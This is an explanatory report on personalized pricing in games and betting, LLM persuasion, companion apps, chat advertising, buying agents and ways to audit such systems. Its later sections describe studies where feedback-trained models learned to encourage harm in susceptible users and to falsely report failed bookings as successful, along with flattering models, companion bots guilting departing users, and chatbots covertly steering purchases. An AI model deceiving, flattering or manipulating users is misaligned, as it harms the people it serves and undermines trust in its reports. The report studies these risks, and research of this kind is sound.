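Players lose a lot compared with 2013, but nearly all of the loss comes from a more profitable single price and the end of free keys. Setting a separate price for each player costs them another $1,100 per million players, or about a tenth of a cent each. When the company could also charge different prices at different gates, individual prices left players about $1,000 per million better off than uniform ones. These differences are too small to show whether personalization hurts the average player.

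Personalization added so little because players' limits were similar. Demand fell sharply once the price passed about 50 coins, so the best individual prices stayed close to 45. In this model, a ban on personalized prices would have prevented almost none of the loss, because the company could have used the same data to find a more profitable single price for everyone.

These results come from a cheap key in a three-month-old game, so they are weak evidence about a $50 chest or the few players who would buy one repeatedly. In the previous section's two-group example, personalization raised revenue by 36% because the groups responded very differently to the expensive offer. Pape and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Dube and Misra of a digital recruiting firm, where personalized pricing brought substantial returns and would often have left customers better off too.

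As in Amano and Simonov's model, compulsive purchases also count as gains to the player.

### When does a personalized discount help?

Personalized prices can help people who would otherwise be priced out. A publisher spends almost nothing on an extra copy of a virtual item, so it can profit from selling one to someone who will pay only a few dollars, as long as other players keep paying more.

Suppose 100 players want a costume. The keen ones would pay up to $12 and the rest up to $5, and the publisher can charge $10 or $4.

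| | 50 keen players | 30 keen players |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if everyone is charged $10 | $500 | $300 |
| Revenue if everyone is charged $4 | $400 | $400 |
| Revenue with personalized prices | $700 | $580 |
| Effect on players, compared with the better single price | 50 more players can buy, and each gains $1 | 30 keen players each pay $6 more |

If 50 of the 100 players are keen, the publisher would charge everyone $10 without personalization. Personalized discounts then let the other 50 buy, and nobody pays more. If only 30 are keen, the publisher would charge everyone $4 without personalization, so personalization brings in no new buyers and only raises the price for keen players. In this example, personalized discounts help if more than 40% of players are keen, because only then does a single price of $10 earn more than one of $4.

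The benefit also depends on the regular price not rising. A publisher that can privately offer a discount to anyone who hesitates risks less by raising the public price, and some of its "discounts" may then be close to the old price.

The case for discounts also assumes that people who pay more can afford to. In the puzzle game, players in richer countries were less sensitive to price, which fits this assumption, but so were less skilled players. A company that priced by skill would have reason to charge weaker players more, even if they had no more money. Regional prices such as Roblox's fit the assumption better than prices based on purchase history, which may single out both wealthy collectors and people who struggle to stop spending.

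### What happened when bettors turned off marketing

Online betting companies, like game publishers, keep a detailed record of every customer. The betting companies also use emails, texts and app notifications to bring customers back. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stopping these messages.

Researchers recruited 400 Australians who bet regularly on sports or races and were willing to opt out of marketing. They randomly assigned about 60% to opt out of messages from every betting company they used, and asked them for proof, such as a screenshot. The others kept receiving messages. For two weeks in July and August 2023, participants reported every 48 hours how many bets they had placed, how much they had bet, and whether betting had caused any of ten short-term harms, such as distress.

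The final analysis covered 227 people. Those who opted out placed 23% fewer bets, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer harms than those who did not. The NSW Government's *New research on wagering marketing and its impact on gambling harm* misreports these figures as the percentages of people who cut back.

Gambling Research Australia's *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (2024), the longer report on the same project, describes the trial as the first real-world experimental evidence that direct marketing causes harm. The evidence is important, but the researchers made the comparison less fair by removing people after random assignment. Of the roughly 250 people told to opt out, they removed 151 who sent no proof of doing so, while the other group had no similar requirement. The 96 who remained may have been more organized or more determined to cut down, and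 they did complete more of the surveys (82–90% in each round, compared with 71–79% in the other group).

Comparing everyone as originally assigned would have avoided this problem but would probably have shown a smaller effect, since many of those 151 people may never have opted out. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own betting, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The direction of the result is believable, especially since it agrees with earlier studies, but 67% may well be too high.

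Those studies also followed people over short periods. *Gambling Marketing Strategies and the Internet*, a 2021 review, describes a week-long diary study of 98 sports bettors and 104 race bettors. Emails were associated with intentions to bet, and texts with actual spending. Betting companies may send more messages to people who already bet heavily, so diary studies alone cannot show that the messages caused the betting.

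The Australian trial compared marketing with no marketing, not personalized messages with standard ones, so it can't show whether personalization caused any of the 67%. Testing this would require another group that received the same number of messages, but with the same offers for everyone.

### Do at-risk users bear more of the harm?

At-risk users could be worse off because the same message affects them more, or because they receive more messages. There is some evidence for both.

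The 2025 review *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* cites a study in which people harmed by gambling were more likely than other bettors to say that direct marketing had led them to spend money they had not planned to. Rockloff and colleagues describe a survey of 1,813 Australian sports bettors in which taking up promotional offers was linked to more impulsive betting among higher-risk gamblers. But people who already regret their gambling may be more inclined to blame the marketing, and impulsive people may seek out offers.

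Rockloff and colleagues also cite research in which people with a current or past gambling disorder often received messages several times a day. Participants described the messages as personally tailored and hard to avoid when they were trying to stop gambling. A company that sends the most offers to its biggest customers will reach many people with gambling problems, because they tend to bet more.

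The type of offer seems to matter too. The NSW Government says bonus bets and matched deposits carried the greatest risk of harm. To get a matched deposit, the customer has to pay in money, and the company adds betting credit in proportion to that payment.

In the trial, 52% of participants had a moderate or high risk of gambling problems. The reduction in harm was measured across all participants, so it does not show whether those at risk benefited more than the others.

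Predicting who is at risk is also difficult. The Commission states in its proposal that vulnerable consumers are "particularly affected" by unfair digital practices. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that vulnerability depends on the situation, since money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure. If so, a study that classifies people only once, by a gambling questionnaire, will miss some of the harm. A system that updates its record of each user daily could respond to a bad week that the questionnaire missed.

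### How far do the betting results apply to games?

Games send similar messages and track players' habits in similar detail, and many sell random rewards. It is reasonable to expect that notifications and limited offers also lead some players to buy things in games they otherwise wouldn't, particularly those who already spend regularly.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to games. The trial's participants had an average age of 45 and typically bet at least once a fortnight, whereas many game players are children and most never pay. Bettors can respond to a reminder in the hope of winning back a loss, but a costume sale doesn't offer that chance. A game notification may also bring someone back only to play for free. Players who ignore a sale today might buy the same item next month, so a fall in spending during a two-week game trial could be a delay rather than a lasting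 change.

Loot boxes with contents that players can sell resemble betting more than fixed-price costumes do. But their link with gambling problems, described earlier, is not evidence of what happens when software chooses who sees them and when.

### The missing studies of companies' own data

Betting research offers a model for better studies. Heirene and Gainsbury, of the University of Sydney, ran a preregistered randomized trial on four Australian betting sites. They started with 31,989 customers, of whom 26,560 were eligible, and tested three messages encouraging people to set limits on their gambling. The messages were sent by email or account notification.

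That is about 117 times as many people as in the marketing trial. All else being equal, the margin of error would be about eleven times smaller, which could be enough to measure effects on at-risk customers separately. A similar trial could compare personalized bonuses with standard ones.

For games, the most useful missing evidence is an independent study linking a publisher's records to players' answers about harm. Loot box research lacks such a study too. Pape and colleagues, like Amano and Simonov, had detailed records of play and purchases but no answers about harm. Researchers would also need to know which offers each player saw, including any they ignored.

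Publishers that test personalization by giving a randomly chosen group of users standard offers already have two groups that can be compared for harm. An independent team could ask users in both groups about regret, debt and loss of control.

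## What changes when the selling system can hold a conversation?

The offer engines described so far choose from a prewritten list of options, such as a few prices, bundles and reminders. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a new message for each user at almost no cost. In the earlier notation, where a policy π picks an action *a* for a user with record *x*, the action can now be any text, and *x* includes what the user has just typed.

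Suppose a player closes a window advertising a discounted $50 chest. An ordinary system records the refusal and may offer a $5 bundle the next day. A chatbot can ask why the player refused. If the player says payday is Friday, it can offer to hold the discount until then. If the player doubts that the chest is worth the money, it can argue that it is, and bring the subject up again weeks later. If the chatbot speaks as a character the player has chatted with every evening for a year, the pitch may feel like advice from a friend.

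The best evidence on such systems comes from outside games: political arguments, an experimental bookshop, simulated therapy chats and companion apps.

### How persuasive are language models?

The largest test concerned politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, most of which were instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

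Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by about 8.3 points compared with a control group. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

| What the researchers changed | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 points |
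| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 points |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 points |
| Information about the user | +0.4 points |

The second row matters most for selling. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction:

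*m*\* = the draft *m* that maximizes *f*(*h*, *m*)

Here *h* is the conversation so far and *f* is the predicted shift in opinion. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts scores about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. The gain therefore depends on how much the drafts differ, which may be why the method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, whose replies vary less. The method raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

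A seller could use the same method with *f* changed to predicted spending, creating an adaptive monetization system that writes its own offers. This system would be easier to train than the political version, because a shop records every purchase automatically, while measuring an opinion requires a survey.

The models persuaded people largely by making many claims. When told to supply facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. But the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A system that learns to maximize persuasion may therefore make more false claims even if nobody tells it to lie.

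#### Did knowing the user help?

Personalization added little in this study. The models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and political party. Personalization raised the effect by an average of 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the basic effect, and no method added more than one point.

An earlier experiment led by Francesco Salvi seems to conflict with this finding. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of agreeing with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than after a debate with a human. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

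Suppose 30 in 100 people would agree more after debating a human. These odds then imply about 34 in 100 for plain GPT-4 and 44 for the personalized version. The range for the personalized version is wide, from 35 to 53, because each condition had only 150 debates. Judging by Hackenburg and colleagues' far more precise estimate, personal details probably do little to make political arguments more persuasive.

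Both studies, however, personalized *arguments*, and used facts about people that were only loosely related to the question being argued. A game publisher knows what a player has bought, at what hour and after which defeat. That information is much more closely related to the decision the publisher wants to influence.

### Steering shoppers toward a sponsored book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested product choice directly by asking 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book from a catalog of 5,495. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were designated as sponsored, but most participants did not know this. Some participants used a search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

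| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column gives the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

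Switching from search to chat made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the models to sell did, and the effect was about the same for all five. The figure was 5.7 percentage points lower with warnings and "Sponsored" labels. That difference could be due to chance, but a modest benefit is also possible.

The chatbots' methods help to explain why labels did so little. They praised nearly all the sponsored books, but their success in getting people to choose those books was most closely associated with playing down the others, by adding warnings or describing them flatly. A label on the sponsored book doesn't alert anyone to a lukewarm description of the book beside it. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation. They rarely made things up outright.

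#### Did persuasion raise spending?

At the end, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced real conviction, since people kept books they had been steered toward about as often as books they had chosen freely.

A less flattering interpretation is that participants were easy to steer because most of them barely wanted the book they had picked. Books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average, yet more than 60% of participants preferred a dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about five percentage points fewer people in the persuasion groups kept theirs.

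On either interpretation, the chatbots shifted demand between books without persuading more people to keep one. That shift is still very valuable to a sponsor. If people kept sponsored books at the typical rate of 35%, about 21% of participants would have chosen and kept a sponsored book after persuasion, compared with about 8% after a search.

### Why a changed opinion is not a purchase

Persuasion that works well on a survey scale may fail to get people to spend money. A participant can move ten points toward a view on tax without giving anything up, but a player who buys a $50 chest has $50 less for other things.

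In another respect, shoppers are easier to persuade. They have come to buy something, and few have firm views on which of two unfamiliar novels is better. This may explain the large effect in the book experiment. Much of the persuasion in the political study came from facts, whereas the chatbots in the book experiment described sponsored books in less analytical language, with more superlatives and emotion. There are even fewer facts to argue about when the product is a costume in a game.

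Average effects also matter less to a publisher than to a political campaign. Each vote counts once, so a campaign needs small shifts in many people. A publisher can earn most of its money from a few heavy spenders, as Amano and Simonov found. A chatbot that had no effect on 98 players in 100 and a large effect on the other two could be very profitable, yet an experiment with 400 people per group might not detect the effect. Neither the political study nor the bookshop study examined heavy spenders or people who struggle to stop buying.

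### What happens when approval is the objective?

A chatbot can learn to manipulate people without being told to sell anything. Developers often improve their models with feedback, which users give for free when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. If training rewards a thumbs-up, it optimizes the model for users' approval.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. The model talked with users simulated by other language models and received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained it on the best and worst conversations and repeated the cycle.

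The model developed harmful behaviors within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when simulated users wanted that encouragement. In another setting, it learned to report that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed and the user could not see the failure.

At first every simulated user rewarded this behavior, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share to 2% in the therapy chats. The model learned to encourage harm in those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The arithmetic is simple:

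average approval = 0.98 × approval from ordinary users + 0.02 × approval from susceptible users

If the model can tell the groups apart, it can raise the second term without lowering the first. The small size of the group slows the model's learning but doesn't protect the group's members. The system in the earlier $50 chest example had only crude signals. People reveal much more in conversation than in a purchase record, which should make them easier to sort into groups.

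Sorting users was fairly easy in this simulation because the model had a description of each one, and the susceptible users came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the result held without such direct hints.

The remedies tested only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking test the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the changes, which is a problem for anyone testing such systems.

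The study had no real users. It shows what training can do if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people do.

#### The flattering GPT-4o

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Small user trials before the release had looked positive, as one would expect if people liked the flattery.

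Users noticed quickly because the flattery was widespread. If the model had flattered only the most receptive 2% of users, most people would have had nothing to complain about, and those affected might have been pleased.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. They make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which benefit from longer use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave.

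Researchers tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges. They recorded 200 replies per app. Across five of the apps, the app tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of conversations, using guilt, pressure or a teaser. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this.

These figures cover only replies to goodbyes, and most conversations end without a goodbye. In chat records from other bots, 12% to 23% of conversations contained one. If the five apps had similar rates, a manipulative reply would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The audit cannot establish that the companies designed these replies. Users create Character.ai's characters, for instance, and some users may have wanted a possessive character. Training the bots to increase engagement could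 also have produced this behavior.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each got one of six replies and could stay or leave. A separate group of 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Likely to stop using the app |
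|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The teaser kept people chatting longest and didn't make them want to quit any more than the neutral farewell did. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the teaser raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and that it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. A contextual bandit optimized for engagement would soon favor the teaser. Adding a penalty for lost users would steer it away from the arm-grabbing message, but it would still use the teaser.

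But the extra use was short and often reluctant. Among 250 people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. The experiment doesn't show whether such tricks keep customers for months. None of the manipulative replies included a request for money. An app could make an offer at that point, but how many people would pay is unknown.

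### How chat products earn money

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in 2026. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, January 2026) announced tests in the free version and in Go, a plan that costs $8 a month in the United States. More expensive plans stayed free of advertising. By the end of August, advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI lists advertising as a source of revenue alongside consumer subscriptions, business products and fees from developers who build on its models.

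ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users at the time, so advertising earned less than $1 per user per year, far less than the $96 a year that a Go subscriber in the United States pays. But most of the room for growth is among people who don't pay, and better-targeted advertising is an obvious way to earn more from them.

Sales commissions are a third possibility. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting shoppers buy some products inside ChatGPT, and merchants paid a fee on each sale. OpenAI's August 2026 list of income sources does not include commissions.

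#### One objective for answers, another for ads

OpenAI says that it optimizes ChatGPT's answers to be most helpful to the user, that advertising does not influence those answers, and that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. It also said it would keep ads away from under-18s and from sensitive subjects such as mental health.

The advertising system has a different goal. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, says the system selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes" and that businesses can have campaigns optimized for conversions, such as purchases. The system considers the current conversation and, if the user allows personalization, other signals from their use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* adds that during the test, those signals included past chats and past responses to ads.

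EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system selects ads for ChatGPT. Software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, then uses them to find possible ads. A specially trained language model interprets the chat and proposes candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that the system tracks what the user wants over several turns and runs an auction among advertisers.

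The separation addresses the worst problem in the bookshop experiment, where the model that gave the advice also had instructions to sell. If OpenAI keeps to it, advertising should not lead ChatGPT to disparage rival products in its answers, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it does. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's accuracy if its maker trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't train its models this way, but the objection would apply if it started to. OpenAI also needs some way to measure which answer is "most helpful", and the GPT-4o episode showed that a model can learn to flatter users when their approval is part of that measure.

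#### Advertisements that talk back

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. Businesses pay for these chatbots, which start a conversation when a user clicks an ad. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), a Korean news report, says that the test involves some US advertisers and that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's ordinary answers. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes an early version in which a business can write its own instructions for the agent, connect its product list and collect customers' contact details.

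This resembles the labeled condition in the bookshop experiment, where 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The comparison is imperfect because those participants used what looked like a general shopping assistant. Someone who clicks on a hotel's advertisement knows the hotel wants to sell a room and may be more skeptical of what its agent says. An experiment could compare the two situations. It would be more useful to measure whether customers still want the purchase a month later, since a system can be optimized for conversions without regard to that.

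### Agents that buy for the user

A language model can also act for the buyer. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. A buying agent also chooses the product and completes the purchase itself.

Such an agent could remove much of the pressure described in earlier sections. Countdown timers and suspenseful animations have no obvious effect on a program that only needs the price and the odds. Before a player buys draws in *Genshin Impact*, the agent could convert the currencies and estimate how much a particular hero will cost. It could also hide promotional messages, which seems to have reduced betting in Rockloff and colleagues' trial. It could enforce a monthly limit that the player set while calm, although a limit the player can cancel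 at any time would offer less protection than a cap in the game.

All of this depends on whom the agent serves. The five models in the bookshop promoted whatever books the shop had marked, and did so more subtly when told to hide the promotion. The same models could presumably have searched for the best book just as skillfully. An agent that buys for a customer without showing the alternatives wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

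A commission can bias an agent by degrees. Suppose it picks the product with the highest score

*score* = *v* + λ*c*

where *v* is the benefit to the user after paying the price, *c* is the commission, and λ is how much weight the agent gives to the commission. It then chooses product B over a better product A whenever

*v*ᴀ − *v*ʙ < λ(*c*ʙ − *c*ᴀ)

If B pays $5 more in commission and λ is 0.1, the agent will choose B as long as it is less than 50 cents worse for the user. Few buyers would notice a loss that small, but B's seller would get the sale whenever the two options were nearly equal. If λ is 1, the user can lose up to $5 on each purchase.

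The agent's owner may never have set λ, because a system that learns from revenue could acquire the bias from its data, just as an offer engine can learn to target people who struggle to stop spending. One user's receipts would be poor evidence of the bias, because each choice would look reasonable by itself. The owner could test for it by running the agent on the same requests with the commissions removed and counting how many choices change.

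## How can an adaptive system be tested for harm?

An inspector who checks a single account sees only what one player gets on one day, so a useful test has to examine the system's policy for choosing offers and the objective that shaped it. The test also has to establish how the offers affect people, which usually takes a different method.

### Examining the objective and the policy

The simplest check is to ask the company what the system maximizes, which facts about players it uses and which actions it can choose. The answers can settle some questions. For example, a system that only sets the order of items in the shop cannot charge two players different prices. If the objective is revenue over seven days and a refund on day ten doesn't count against it, training does not discourage sales that players soon regret.

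An inspector can learn much more about which players the policy singles out by running a working copy of it than by reading a list of its inputs, since none of the inputs has to refer to vulnerability. The inspector could run the policy on a million past player records and count the players it would offer a $50 chest, then change one detail in each record, such as the hour of the last purchase, and count again. If the policy offered the chest to 4% of all players but to 30% of those who had bought three things within an hour, the inspector would know where to look for harm, but not whether those players bought the chest or regretted it.

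Few inspectors get this kind of access. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), but hardly any games are large enough to be covered.

### Test accounts that imitate different players

Outsiders can instead open many accounts and make them behave like different users. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, did this on the social network X with 1,120 accounts. They wrote 14 personas, each with a fixed background and political outlook, and gave each persona 80 accounts. Twenty of these were the baseline, and the other 60 formed three groups of 20 that differed from the baseline only in apparent age, gender or location. For 24 days in November 2024, GPT-4o used the persona's description to choose how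 each account would respond to the posts it was shown.

All 80 accounts followed the same instructions, so the team could separate X's response to a user's apparent age from its response to the user's behavior. They measured

E[*Y* | *s*₁, *b*] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *b*]

where *b* is the fixed behavior, *s*₁ and *s*₀ are two versions of a detail such as age, and *Y* is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed.

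Averaged over all personas, the three details made little difference. Within single personas, however, significant effects appeared about twice as often as chance would predict, and the same change could raise exposure to some content for one persona and lower it for another. About half of those effects may be due to chance, but the overall pattern is evidence that X responded differently to different kinds of user, which an inspector who looked only at the average would have missed.

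In a game, researchers could vary the apparent age of test accounts while holding spending fixed, or vary spending while holding apparent age fixed. Imitating paying players would require real purchases. If 80 accounts spent $500 each, a single persona would cost $40,000.

Test accounts are also usually new and simple. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, covered four topics in one location for ten days. Each simulated teenager had a single interest, and the researchers had to keep the platform from banning the accounts. These limits would matter more in a game, where the most profitable players may have years of purchases on record. A publisher that recognized the accounts could also show them less aggressive offers. Researchers can use test accounts to record offers, but not to measure whether players overspend or regret their purchases.

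### Comparing players with and without personalization

The randomized comparison proposed earlier, between players who get personalized offers and players who get standard ones, would measure how personalization affects people. In *Experimentation in Gaming*, a guide for game companies, Runge (2025) recommends withholding a new feature from a small group of players for longer, since players often respond well at first just because a feature is new. The guide also advises companies to analyze results separately by players' skill, spending and time in the game.

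A test's result depends on what the comparison group gets. If that group's standard offer is a $50 chest with a false countdown, personalization might add no harm because everyone is already under pressure. Players also talk and compete with each other, so an offer to one group can affect the other. And a learned policy keeps changing, so a test from March is weak evidence about the policy in November unless the company maintains the comparison group.

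A bandit's records can serve as a smaller experiment because the bandit keeps making some offers at random. Researchers can compare players who were randomly offered the chest with similar players who were randomly offered the bundle. This comparison can measure the effect of one offer, but not the effect of months of personalized offers, since each player will have received a mixture of offers over that time.

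### How an average hides the harm

Suppose 1% of players are at-risk users, and a new policy raises the share of them who overspend from 10% to 15%. If 1% of all players overspent before, the overall rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points (1% of 5 points), to 1.05%. In a game with 10 million players, 5,000 more people would overspend.

The number of players a test needs in each group is roughly

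*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

where *p* is the rate of overspending and δ is the change to detect. The 16 comes from two conventional choices. The test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none.

For all players, *p* is about 0.01 and δ is 0.0005, so the test needs about 630,000 players per group. Among at-risk users alone, *p* averages 0.125 and δ is 0.05, so it needs only 700 per group.

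A company with 100,000 players in each group would miss the harm about four times in five. It could then truthfully report finding no significant effect on overspending, even though about 50 more people had overspent in the personalized group than in the other group.

Testing only at-risk users requires a way to identify them, but even a poor method helps. The table assumes that a flag marks every at-risk user along with some others, whose overspending stays at about 0.9%.

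| Players in the test | Share who are at risk | Overspending rate | Needed per group | Players per group to find that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1% | 1.00% → 1.05% | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| Flagged, nine in ten wrongly | 10% | 1.8% → 2.3% | 13,000 | 130,000 |
| Flagged, half wrongly | 50% | 5.5% → 8.0% | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Flagged, none wrongly | 100% | 10% → 15% | 700 | 70,000 |

Even when nine in ten of the players it marks are not at risk, a flag cuts the number of players a test needs by about four fifths. If the flag missed half of the at-risk players, the figures in the table's last column would double, and testers would have to assume that the players it missed respond like those it caught.

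Changes in spending are harder to detect than changes in a yes-or-no outcome because a few players spend so much. Runge notes that loot boxes and expensive purchases skew spending and make experiments less precise. Suppose players in two games spend $1 on average, but in the first game 1% of players spend $100 each, and in the second 0.1% spend $1,000 each. Detecting a 10% rise in average spending would take about 160,000 players per group in the first game and 1.6 million in the second.

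### Who counts as at risk?

Company logs are the easiest place to look for signs of harm. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a review, cites two studies in which records of how often gamblers deposited money and how much they lost helped identify high-risk groups. The nearest equivalents in a game would be purchases per week and total spending, but neither distinguishes a wealthy collector from someone in debt.

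Researchers should flag at-risk players using records that predate the new policy. If they instead flagged anyone who spent more than $200 during the test, a policy that pushed ordinary players over $200 would add them to the at-risk group, and the two groups being compared would no longer contain the same kinds of people.

Questionnaires measure harm more directly, but they also miss people. The PGSI, the nine-question gambling survey described earlier, gives a score from 0 to 27. A score of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. *Affected Other Prevalence and Profiles* reports that the PGSI has a sensitivity of 0.62 to 0.83 compared with other measures of gambling severity, so it misses 17% to 38% of the people those measures identify.

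Researchers also disagree about what counts as problem gambling. Among the studies covered by *A scoping review of routinely collected linked data*, four counted any score of 1 or more, while two required at least 3. Studies that relied on diagnoses in patient registries typically found fewer cases than surveys did, and the review warns that research of this kind may underrepresent people with milder harm. A company that chose the definition after seeing the results could usually find one that made its policy look safe, so an auditor should set the definition in advance.

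### What to measure, and how a company could game it

A good definition of overspending is spending beyond a limit the player chose, because it relies on the player's own judgment. Other measures can capture harm to players who never set a limit, but a company that knows which measures an auditor will use can improve any of these figures without helping players.

| Measure | How to improve the figure without reducing harm | A version that is harder to game |
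|---|---|---|
| Spending beyond a player's own limit | Suggest a high limit, or prompt players to raise it | Use the first limit each player chose, and report how many players set one |
| Regret and refund requests | Make refunds slow or hard to find | Have outsiders ask a random sample of buyers a month later |
| Night-time spending | Send the same offers in the early evening | Report spending over the whole day as well |
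| Share of revenue from at-risk users | Narrow the definition, or earn more from everyone else | Fix the definition and report revenue per at-risk user |

Refund requests are a particularly poor measure by themselves. Most of the mobile loot box games in the British government's inspection had no in-game way to request a refund, so a low number of requests would mean little. Surveys avoid this problem, but their timing matters because a buyer may still be excited an hour after winning a rare hero and feel differently when the credit card bill arrives.

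Night-time spending is only a warning sign, since some people work late shifts. A more informative test is whether the system sends more offers at night to people who have broken their limits before.

At-risk users' share of revenue can fall even when they spend as much as before. In the earlier example of the $50 chest, players with poor control supplied 40% of revenue under the learned policy. If the company doubled its revenue from everyone else, the share from players with poor control would drop to 25%, even though they spent the same amount.

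A company could also add these measures to the system's objective, for instance by subtracting a penalty each time a player exceeds a limit. This might reduce harm, but training would also favor other ways of lowering the penalty, such as selling to players who have set no limit. An auditor would therefore need at least one measure that the system is not trained on.

### Simulated users

Tests on simulated players expose nobody to harm, and researchers can repeat them thousands of times. Researchers also set each simulated player's preferences, so they can tell exactly when an offer left that player worse off.

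*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses this advantage to test a shopping assistant that influences people through the questions it asks. In 40 test cases, a language model chose the sponsored product 16 times after a neutral question and 28 times after a one-sided question. All 12 extra choices left the simulated shopper worse off. A second language model given the same questions made the same choice as the first in every case. The paper doesn't compare these results with the choices of human shoppers, who might respond differently even though the two models agreed.

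Other evidence suggests that simulated shoppers are poor substitutes for real ones. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a test on 31,865 real online shopping sessions in which the best language model given only instructions predicted the shopper's next action just 11.86% of the time. The models also tended to buy more than the real shoppers. An auditor who used them to estimate overspending could find harm where there was none, or miss a difference between two policies because the simulated players bought under both.

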